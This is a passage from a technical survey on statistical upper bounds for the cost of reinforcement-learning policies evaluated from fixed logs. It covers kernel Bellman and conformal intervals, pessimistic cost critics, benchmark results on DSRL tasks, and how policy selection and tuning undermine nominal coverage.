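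The horizon matters much more than the choice of inequality. Suppose the target policy in the coin-tossing example, which always goes left, never incurs a cost. To obtain an upper bound of 0.05, the method of Thomas and colleagues needs about 100,000 trajectories of 5 steps, 3.4 million of 10 steps or 3.4 billion of 20 steps. A normal bound needs about a third as many, but that number also doubles with each additional step.

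Jiang and Li point out that Hoeffding's inequality also applies to doubly robust scores, but its margin depends on their largest possible size, which still depends on the largest weight. A good value model makes typical scores smaller but doesn't necessarily tighten this bound.

Rare rewards are easier to bound from below than rare costs are from above. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a marketing task simulated from a large company's website data. Users clicked on about 0.4% of advertisements, and the old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step run and the new one 0.086. The lower bound for the new policy was 0.077 with 2 million runs, just enough to show an improvement, and 0.0803 with 5 million. Most runs had no clicks, so most weighted returns were zero and their variance was low. In an upper bound on a rare cost, a run without a costly event contributes its full weight. For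 the short cut, this makes the standard deviation 4.3 times as large as in a lower bound on an equally rare reward.

For one-step decisions, *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) derives lower bounds on reward from an estimator that divides by the sum of the importance weights, and accounts for the bias this causes. These bounds were tighter than those of the main competing methods on synthetic and real data.

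### Kernel Bellman intervals

Product weights can be avoided by asking which Q-functions are consistent with the recorded transitions. For the true $Q$, the prediction error $\delta_i$, which measures how much worse a recorded step turned out than $Q$ predicted, averages zero at every state and action. One cannot test a candidate $Q$ by averaging $\delta_i^2$, because even the true $Q$ has large squared errors if transitions are noisy. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, compare errors in pairs instead:

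$$L(Q)=\sqrt{\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\delta_i\,k(x_i,x_j)\,\delta_j}.$$

The kernel $k$ measures how similar two state-action pairs $x_i$ and $x_j$ are. Noise in different records tends to cancel, but if $Q$ understates the cost throughout the loading bay, the errors there are mostly positive and their products add up. The upper bound is the highest policy cost given by any $Q$ in a chosen class $\mathcal F$ with $L(Q)$ below a threshold. The bound is valid if $\mathcal F$ contains the true $Q$ and the threshold is high enough that the true $Q$ has a loss below it with the required probability.

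Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, prove that the true $Q$ passes with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the threshold is

$$\varepsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{2B\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible value of $\delta_i^2\,k(x_i,x_i)$. At 10,000 transitions this is about seven times lower than the 2020 threshold with the same $B$. The result requires only that each cost and next state follow the environment's probabilities, given the current state and action. Records may depend on each other, and the behaviour policy may be unknown or change over time.

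The margin no longer grows exponentially with the horizon, but it is still large. Raising every value of $Q$ by $m$ changes each prediction error by only $(1-\gamma)m$, so if the class allows such shifts, the test cannot exclude an $m$ of about $\varepsilon_n/(1-\gamma)$. With 10,000 transitions, per-step costs up to 1 and a kernel with a maximum of 1, this margin is 2.7 at $\gamma=0.9$, where the largest possible total discounted cost is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$ the margin is 272, far above the largest possible total of 100, and reducing it to 5 takes about 30 million transitions.

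In practice, the intervals are tight largely because the class $\mathcal F$ is small. The 2020 paper tests nominal 90% intervals on two control tasks, Inverted Pendulum and Puck Mountain, with $\gamma=0.95$ and only 10 features by default. The intervals were tight, and their average over 50 trials contained the true value, but this average doesn't show how often individual intervals missed it. Using fewer features made the intervals narrower but, as Feng and colleagues note, also raises the risk of misspecification.

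The 2021 paper proves that some restriction on $Q$ is unavoidable. The data constrain $Q$ only at recorded states, so if the target policy can start in an unrecorded state, an unrestricted $Q$ can take any value there and the bound is infinite. One can reject a class $\mathcal F$ if none of its members passes the test, but one can't confirm a class from the data. In the earlier example of collision costs at 3 m/s, a class of straight lines passes the test perfectly, yet with enough data its upper bound falls to 7, below the true cost of 9.

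The same test can check an existing estimate. If a fitted Q-function fails the test, its error is too large to be sampling noise.

### Minimax intervals

As in CoinDICE, an incomplete search leaves the upper bound too low. Feng and colleagues avoid this in 2021 with a second form of the bound. For any candidate correction ratios $w$, the policy cost is at most

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal F}\Big\{\mathbb E[Q(s_0,a_0)]+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\underset{\text{transitions}}{\text{average}}\;w(s,a)\,\delta\Big\}$$

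plus a margin for sampling noise that grows with the size of $w$. The expression in braces is the doubly robust estimate. With a kernel-based class, the maximum has an exact formula, so only the search for a good $w$ remains. A poor $w$ makes the bound looser but not invalid.

Minimising this expression over $w$ without the noise margin gives a minimax value interval, as in Jiang and Huang's *Minimax Confidence Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (2020). The interval accounts for approximation error in the weights. In the loading bay, using a ratio of 2 instead of 3 can make the doubly robust estimate too low by 1 if the class allows average prediction errors of up to 0.5. The minimax bound adds this 1, so it remains valid if the class contains the true $Q$. The roles can also be swapped, so that if the class of ratios contains the true one, the maximum over ratios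 is a valid bound for any fixed $Q$.

Feng and colleagues point out in both their papers that Jiang and Huang's interval leaves out sampling error. If 100 recorded steps in the corridor contain no jam and the model is a table, both ends of the interval are zero, however likely a jam is. Kernel Bellman intervals include sampling error, but like minimax intervals built on a class of Q-functions, they are not guaranteed to hold if the true $Q$ lies outside the class. The finite-sample version of CoinDICE covers both sampling error and some approximation error, but it is very loose.

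### Conformal ranges for a single run

Conformal prediction uses data held out from training to turn any predictor's output into a range with guaranteed coverage. With 99 held-out runs, the upper limit on a new run's cost is its predicted cost plus the 95th smallest held-out excess, where a run's excess is its actual cost minus its predicted cost. If the new run is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its excess is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the limit holds with probability at least 95%.

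This limit applies to the cost of a single trajectory, but a budget applies to the average cost. If 4% of runs end in a crash that costs 1 and the rest cost nothing, an upper limit of zero is correct for 96% of runs, yet the policy's cost is 0.04, four times a budget of 0.01. Assuming the worst cost in the 5% of runs that the limit is allowed to miss would give a limit of 0.05 on the average, but that 5% is an average over datasets as well as runs. When costs vary a lot, the single-run range is much too wide to serve as a bound on the mean, and more data will not shrink it below the natural spread of costs.

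When the policy changes, the held-out runs must be reweighted before the quantile is taken. For the short cut, only recorded short cuts count, and at least 19 are needed before a 95% limit can be lower than the maximum cost. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere weight whole trajectories in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Gan, Lu and colleagues say in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) that the variance of these weights becomes a problem over long runs.

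Gan and colleagues extend the approach to runs that continue beyond the end of the records:

1. Learn the distribution of long-run returns under the target policy.
2. For each held-out starting point, add up $k$ recorded rewards and a discounted random draw from the learned distribution for everything after them.
3. Sample these partial returns according to the policies' action probabilities over the $k$ steps and an estimated correction for the starting state.
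4. Take a quantile of the prediction errors, then repeat with new samples and combine the resulting intervals.

Both learned ingredients weaken the guarantee. In the limit of many held-out records, coverage is at least the nominal level minus

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|\hat w-w|+\sqrt{2\,M\,\gamma^k\,\mathbb E[W]}.$$

$w$ is the true weight, scaled to average 1, and $\hat w$ is its estimate. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true return distributions, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. $M$ is the highest density of the true distribution. An average error of 0.2 in the weights lowers the guarantee by 10 percentage points. A larger $k$ reduces the second term but makes the weights harder to estimate.

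The second term also assumes that returns have a density. A safety cost that is exactly zero in most runs has no density, so the theorem does not apply to it.

In a two-state test problem with $\gamma=0.8$, nominal 90% intervals gave these results over 100 repetitions with a changed policy:

| Recorded steps $k$ | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 5 | 93% | 8.90 |
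| 8 | 94% | 9.26 |

These results are good, but the change of policy was easy because no single action became more than 1.5 times as likely. The intervals are long because each is a range for one return, not a bound on the mean. If returns are roughly normal, the average of 400 independent returns would have a 90% interval only about 0.4 long.

In the main experiments, Gan and colleagues also used accurate long-run returns from the simulator to choose a setting for combining the intervals. An analyst with fixed logs does not have these returns. Across the values they tried, with $k$ from 2 to 4, coverage under the changed policy ranged from 91% to 97%. They reported that, on runs of 20 steps, their method had better coverage and interval lengths than Foffano and colleagues' method, which they implemented themselves.

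### What does UNIQ calibrate?

*UNIQ*, which rescales ensemble disagreement, uses conformal calibration for a different purpose. It holds out some transitions from the dataset and computes how badly the ensemble's average value function $\bar V$ fits each one:

$$\alpha_i=\big|r_i+\gamma\bar V(s_i')-\bar V(s_i)\big|.$$

The method then takes a high quantile $\hat q$ of these errors and divides the ensemble's disagreement at each state by $\hat q$. It learns more cautiously where this ratio is above 1.

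The bound thus covers the error on a single transition. If a new transition is drawn from the same distribution as the dataset, its error will be below $\hat q$ with the stated probability. The paper describes the division as a global rescaling that makes disagreement comparable across tasks, not as a guarantee for individual states.

The quantile does not bound the long-run cost of a new policy, which may visit other states and take other actions. Even if the same quantile held for the new policy's transitions, an error of 0.1 at every step could add up to 10 at $\gamma=0.99$, and the errors on the remaining transitions would have no limit. The rescaling also changes the uncertainty in the wrong direction for a bound. If the value function fits the held-out data twice as badly, $\hat q$ doubles and the rescaled uncertainty halves.

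Even the one-step guarantee may fail in use, because the method reuses the same held-out transitions to recompute $\hat q$ as training continues and to help select its penalty weight. The paper states that coverage holds at calibration time but not throughout training.

The rescaling seems to help policy learning. UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine benchmark tasks, compared with 81.6 for the method it extends. In a single-seed test on one of those tasks, removing the calibration reduced the score from 59.3 to 16.1. The penalty weight still needed tuning for each task.

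### Actions that the data lack

Suppose the new policy turns right at a junction in 30% of runs, and the old policy never did. The old policy's data then contain no right turns, so each method needs a further assumption about the turn, even if its bound holds with a finite sample.

The weighted bound for costs needs only a known maximum cost. Thomas and colleagues prove that actions missing from the data can only reduce the expected weighted return, so a lower bound on reward stays valid. The same argument holds for avoided cost, which is the maximum cost minus the actual cost. Runs that turn right never appear in the average, so the bound treats them all as having the maximum cost of 1 and can never settle below 0.30. Weighting the costs directly would treat the same runs as having zero cost.

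In a kernel Bellman or minimax interval, the cost of the turn comes from the assumed class of Q-functions, which may, for example, give similar actions similar costs. The interval may be much tighter than 0.30, but the assumption can't be checked from the logs. Gan and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy takes every action with at least some minimum positive probability, which excludes this case. If an analyst applied their method anyway, the calibration sample would contain no right turns, and the range would describe only runs without them.

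## Does a bound still hold for a policy that was chosen to satisfy it?

Most of the bounds so far apply to a policy that someone chose before looking at the data. Learning a safe policy from a fixed dataset breaks this condition, because the learner uses the same data to search for a policy whose estimated cost is within budget. The search tends to select policies whose costs are underestimated by chance, so a nominal 95% bound can fail far more than 5% of the time for the selected policy.

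### How a search defeats the bound

Suppose 20 candidate policies are all slightly over budget, and each has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%.$$

Candidate policies are usually evaluated on the same dataset, so their errors are correlated. If the errors are normal with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the probability that at least one of 20 95% upper bounds is too low is about 34%. This is lower than with independent errors, but still nearly seven times the nominal 5%. Picking the policy with the lowest estimated cost is enough to make its bound unreliable. Among 20 policies with equal true costs and independent normal errors, the lowest estimate is on average 1.87 standard errors too low, which is more than the 1.645 standard errors that a 95% bound usually adds.

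A learner that adjusts parameters searches over far more policies than an analyst choosing from a list. Suppose the error in estimated cost is linear in 100 policy parameters, and every policy one unit away from the old one has the same standard error. Among these policies, the largest underestimate of cost is about $\sqrt{100}=10$ standard errors. With a million parameters, it is about 1,000. The learner uses only the estimated cost, so it can't distinguish a real saving from an underestimate.

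Such errors are easy to find when costs are rare. Suppose a warehouse has 50 shortcuts, 5% of runs through each end in a crash, and the logs contain 20 runs of each. About 18 of the shortcuts will have no recorded crash. A learner that prefers low estimated costs will choose one of those 18, and a normal or bootstrap bound for its choice will be zero.

The same effect occurs when training a cost critic, a network that estimates long-run cost as fitted Q-evaluation does, but while the policy keeps changing. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that the lowest of several noisy cost estimates is too low on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. With five equally costly actions and a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate is too low by about 0.12 on average. The next round of regression uses this estimate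 as a target, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the errors could add up to about 11.5.

Learners that can collect new data also have this problem. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, note that the problem often leads to unsafe policies when the learner reuses data from earlier policies. Their critics predict a distribution of costs, and the method discards the lowest part of it to raise the estimates.

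### Raising the cost critic's estimates

Safe offline learners usually correct for this by making the cost critic pessimistic, much as MOPO penalises a dynamics model. Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), the 2021 method of Xu and colleagues, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It trains the cost critic $Q_c$ to minimise

$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

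where $y$ is the usual regression target and $\nu$ selects those of the policy's proposed actions that look unfamiliar. The second term pushes up their predicted costs, and $\alpha$ controls how hard. A separate threshold decides what counts as unfamiliar, using a generative model of the recorded actions. The policy then maximises estimated reward, but actions with a predicted cost above the budget $b$ count for nothing.

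In a small problem with exact regressions, the result is

$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=Q_c(s,a)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\frac{\nu(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and the sum starts from $s$ and $a$. This is again a true cost plus a discounted sum of penalties. If $\nu$ chooses an action at least $1/\epsilon$ times as often as the behaviour policy does, $\alpha=2\epsilon b$ is enough to raise its predicted cost to the budget, because the first penalty alone is then at least $b$. (Xu and colleagues give a more complicated condition, but their proof assumes that a certain matrix has no negative entries, when only its inverse has this property.)

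Xu and colleagues also prove that the final policy's *estimated* cost is within budget. The true cost is within budget too if the critic doesn't understate it. However, their analysis leaves out sampling noise, and the formula for $\hat Q_c$ excludes actions with no records. In practice, CPQ adjusts $\alpha$ until the average predicted cost of unfamiliar actions reaches $1.5b$. That number marks the actions as forbidden and is not an estimate of their cost. A policy that takes only familiar actions gets little or no margin for error.

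Guo and colleagues instead train an ensemble of cost critics and use

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,Q_{c,i}(s,a)+k\,\text{sd}_i\,Q_{c,i}(s,a).$$

The constant $k$ sets the size of the margin. The method averages this upper confidence bound over starting states and actions and compares the result with the budget. The next training step raises reward if the bound is well below the budget, lowers cost if it is well above, and combines the two aims in between. Averaging the spread state by state is cautious, because it gives a margin at least as large as the spread in the critics' estimates of policy cost. However, $k=1.645$ would give a 95% bound only if the critics' disagreement were calibrated. Even then, training could settle on a policy whose cost all the critics underestimate.

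A third method deliberately overestimates costs for dangerous actions as well as unfamiliar ones. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, generate artificial state-action pairs and keep those that a classifier labels unsafe or that look unlike the data. They train the critic to minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y)^2\big]-\lambda_c\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]-\epsilon_{\text{cost}}\Big).$$

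Here $\epsilon_{\text{cost}}$ is the level that the average predicted cost of the generated pairs must reach. Training increases the multiplier $\lambda_c$ while the average is below that level. As in CPQ, the target applies to an average, so individual dangerous actions can keep a low predicted cost.

The classifier learns from how soon a cost follows each recorded action. At the default threshold, its horizon is about 14 steps, so it can flag an action that doesn't cause a collision until several steps later.

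### Bounds based on staying close to the old policy

Guo and colleagues also prove a bound that survives selection, because it holds for every policy close enough to the behaviour policy:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\beta)+\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma A)\sqrt{2D}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$D$ is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost per step, and $A$ measures how much worse the behaviour policy's actions can be than the new policy's.

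They interpret the result as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, but the second term is usually enormous. With $\gamma=0.99$, $c_{\max}=1$, $A=0$ and $D=0.01$, the term is 1,414, although no policy can cost more than 100. To keep it below 5, $D$ would have to be about one ten-millionth, so the new policy would have to be almost identical to the old one. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound on how far a policy can exceed its budget, with the same factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

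### Did the trained policies stay within budget?

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots with a limit on total motor torque. Half of each dataset came from a policy that met the limit and half from one that did not. CPQ met the limit on all three robots, sometimes staying further below it than necessary because it had wrongly flagged familiar actions. An earlier method by Le and colleagues, which constrains an ordinary fitted-Q estimate, diverged on all three.

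Since 2023, most comparisons have used DSRL, the benchmark on which Kim and colleagues tested COptiDICE. Researchers train a policy on each task's fixed dataset, run it in the simulator and divide its average cost per episode by the budget. They call the policy safe if the result is at most 1.

Guo and colleagues report costs of 0.89, 0.00, 0.79 and 0.30 on four robots with speed limits. Tao and colleagues report costs that average less than a tenth of the budget over nine tasks and are at most 0.21 on any task. LSPC, a method from Koirala and colleagues, learns to generate actions with low estimated costs and then picks ones with high rewards. Its reward-seeking version stayed within budget on all 28 tasks.

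The newest comparison gives a less favourable picture of the methods that it retests. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, introduce a method called FOCAL. It estimates from which states a policy could avoid every future violation, then seeks reward in those states and fewer violations in the rest. They ran it and seven other methods on 26 tasks:

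| Method | Tasks over budget in its own paper | Tasks over budget in the 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0 of 3 | 14 of 26 |
| LSPC | 0 of 28 | 11 of 26 |
| FOCAL | 0 of 26 | 0 of 26 (same tests) |

COptiDICE was over budget on 24 of the 26 tasks. FISOR, which tries to avoid violations at every step instead of limiting their average, was the only other method within budget on all 26. However, Tao and colleagues measured its cost at 2.31 times the budget on one task.

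Tighter budgets probably explain part of LSPC's decline. The two papers list the same rewards for FISOR on most tasks, but the later one lists costs several times higher relative to the budget. On the CarRun task, FISOR's cost relative to the budget is 3.5 times as high in the later paper, while LSPC's is about 16 times as high, so something else must have changed.

Results for the same method can differ greatly between papers, even with the same cost limit. With a limit of 10 per episode, Guo and colleagues found that CPQ's cost was 14.7 times the limit on HalfCheetah and zero on Hopper. Keswani and colleagues found that it was 2.56 times the limit on HalfCheetah and 15.02 times on Hopper. One paper's success with a method is therefore weak evidence that others will succeed with it.

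An average cost under the budget can also hide individual runs that exceed it. On a navigation task called CarGoal2, FOCAL's three training runs had a mean cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10, where 1 is the budget. Since costs cannot be negative, one run must have cost about 1.9 times the budget and the other two almost nothing. The same reasoning shows that at least one run was over budget on each of four more of FOCAL's 26 tasks. Someone deploying a policy has to pick one of these runs, and it may be over budget even if the average is not.

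Some policies stay within budget by doing almost nothing useful. On the nine driving tasks in the 2026 comparison, CPQ's average cost was 0.24 times the budget, but its average reward was below that of the worst episode in the data.

Whether a policy meets its budget can also depend on a tuning constant. Tao and colleagues varied how many steps ahead their classifier looks and measured the cost relative to the budget:

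| Steps ahead | CarCircle | PointGoal2 | AntVelocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 4.50 | 2.66 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 14 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

At 32 steps, the AntVelocity policy's reward had also fallen to zero. Tao and colleagues found the best value, 6 on the first task and 14 on the other two, by running the policies in the simulator, which an analyst with only logs can't do. If researchers choose settings by their simulator results, that selection also raises the benchmark scores.

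The benchmarks compare a policy's true cost with the budget but never check whether the critic's estimate was above the true cost, so meeting the budget doesn't measure interval coverage. A policy that costs 0.3 times the budget counts as a success even if the critic predicted 0.1 times the budget. Coverage is also the share of repeated datasets on which the bound holds, but the repeated runs use new random seeds on the same dataset. Finally, the critics estimate discounted costs, while the benchmarks add up undiscounted ones.

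Twenty-six tasks are few even for measuring false certification. If they were a random sample of the problems a method will face, no failures in 26 would still be compatible with a failure rate of 11%. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that FOCAL's critic classifies some unsafe actions as safe and that the method gives no guarantee about individual states.

### One final test on held-out data

The simplest remedy is to split the trajectories into two parts before training. The learning algorithm can use the first part in any way and consider any number of candidate policies. After it selects one, the analyst computes a single upper bound on that policy's cost from the second part. Because the second part played no role in choosing the policy, the bound has the same coverage as it would for a policy fixed in advance.

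Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh use this design in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Seldonian algorithms apply it to machine learning more generally. The user specifies which behaviour is unacceptable and how often the algorithm may fail to prevent it, and the algorithm returns no solution if its candidate fails the test.

Computing the bound only on held-out logs widens its margin. With four times the original logs, the warehouse robot's upper bound was 0.091, within its budget of 0.10. If the analyst holds out half of those logs and the estimate stays the same, the bound is 0.099 and the policy just passes. If the analyst holds out a fifth, the bound is 0.116 and the policy fails. Holding out more data leaves less for training, so the candidate policy may be worse.

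Rare costs cause a second difficulty. If the logs contain five failures and a random fifth of the trajectories is held out for testing, there is a 33% chance that the test set contains no failures. A normal or bootstrap bound computed from that set may then be zero.

The analyst can also use the test only once. If a policy fails and the analyst adjusts it and retests it on the same trajectories, the selection effect returns.

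A held-out set removes the advantage that a policy gains from noise in the training data, but not errors that the training and held-out data share. In the earlier collision example, where a straight line understates the cost of driving at 3 m/s, a learner may choose that speed because the line predicts a low cost there. Held-out records from 1 and 2 m/s will produce nearly the same line, so the choice will pass. A test that weights avoided cost assigns the maximum cost to speeds missing from the data, so it would reject the choice if the budget is below that maximum.

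### Correcting for the number of candidates

An analyst who wants to test several policies on the same data can make each test stricter. With $K$ candidates, computing each bound with an allowed failure rate of $0.05/K$ keeps the chance of any failure at or below 5%, however the errors are correlated. For normal errors, this requires the following margins:

| Policies covered | Margin, in standard errors | Data needed for the same width |
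|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1× |
| 20 | 2.81 | 2.9× |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 5.6× |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 10× |
| Every policy in the 100-parameter example | 11.2 | 46× |

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates in a finite list, but calculating it relies on the far tail of the error distribution, where normal approximations are least reliable. The bootstrap is also unreliable there. With 1,000 candidates, each bound is the 99.995th percentile of the resampled estimates, and 2,000 resamples are far too few to estimate it.

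With a million parameters and the same linear assumption, the margin would be about 1,000 standard errors, and offsetting it would take roughly 370,000 times as much data. A correction this large would be unusable, though real networks may be less flexible than their parameter counts suggest.

Collecting new data after each policy update avoids much of this problem. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) explains the difference for linear value functions. With fresh data, the confidence bounds must hold for all the value functions that the algorithm might fit. If the algorithm reuses data from other policies, the bounds must also hold for all the policies it might choose. The proof covers the policy class with a finite set of representative policies and corrects for the number of policies in that set.

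*Explore Once, Evaluate Many* (2026) studies how to accurately evaluate $K$ policies at once in one-step decisions with linear rewards. But the method requires all $K$ policies in advance and collects its own data, so it does not cover a policy that a learner constructs later from old logs.

Choosing when to test is another form of selection. An analyst who recomputes a 95% bound every week and deploys the policy the first time it passes has many chances to be wrong. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which contain a fixed policy's value at all sample sizes simultaneously with a stated probability. The analyst can then stop at any time, but the sequences are wider than an interval for a single sample size, and each covers only one policy.

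### Learning and testing on the same data

Some methods try to avoid setting data aside. *SNPL* (2025) uses algorithmic stability, which means that a learning procedure's output depends only weakly on any single record. A stable procedure can't adapt closely to the noise in a dataset, so a bound computed from the same data needs only a modest correction to be valid.

Adding random noise to the selection is a simple way to get this effect. In the example of 20 equally costly policies, the lowest estimate was too low by 1.87 standard errors on average. Suppose the analyst adds noise with a standard deviation of two standard errors to each estimate, chooses the policy with the lowest noisy result, and then looks at that policy's original estimate. The average understatement falls to 0.84 standard errors. But when the policies differ in cost, the noise will more often lead to a worse choice.

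*Statistical Inference of the Value Function for Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-Horizon Settings* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes another approach for target policies that depend on the data. The method learns a policy from the first block of data, evaluates it on the second, updates it with both, evaluates the new version on the third, and so on. Each version is evaluated on data that was not used to learn it, and every block after the first contributes to the final interval. But the interval combines evaluations of several policies, so it describes the last one well only if the earlier versions had nearly the same cost. Its coverage is guaranteed only in large samples.

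### What simultaneous intervals cover

Simultaneous intervals keep their coverage over a whole collection of quantities, which need not be policies. Luo, Fan and Wu (2025), in *Simultaneous Statistical Inference for Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, construct intervals for the value of a given policy from every starting state. In large samples, all the intervals contain their true values at once with the nominal probability. They are wider than separate intervals by only a logarithmic factor.

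This guarantee is useful if the budget must hold for each starting state and not just on average. In diabetes, which Luo and colleagues use to demonstrate their method, a treatment policy could be within budget on average but far over it for patients who start with very high blood sugar. An analyst can search for the starting state with the highest upper bound without invalidating the result, but the intervals do not cover a search for the policy with the lowest upper bound. The analyst would still need to choose the policy first and then compute the intervals on data from held-out patients.
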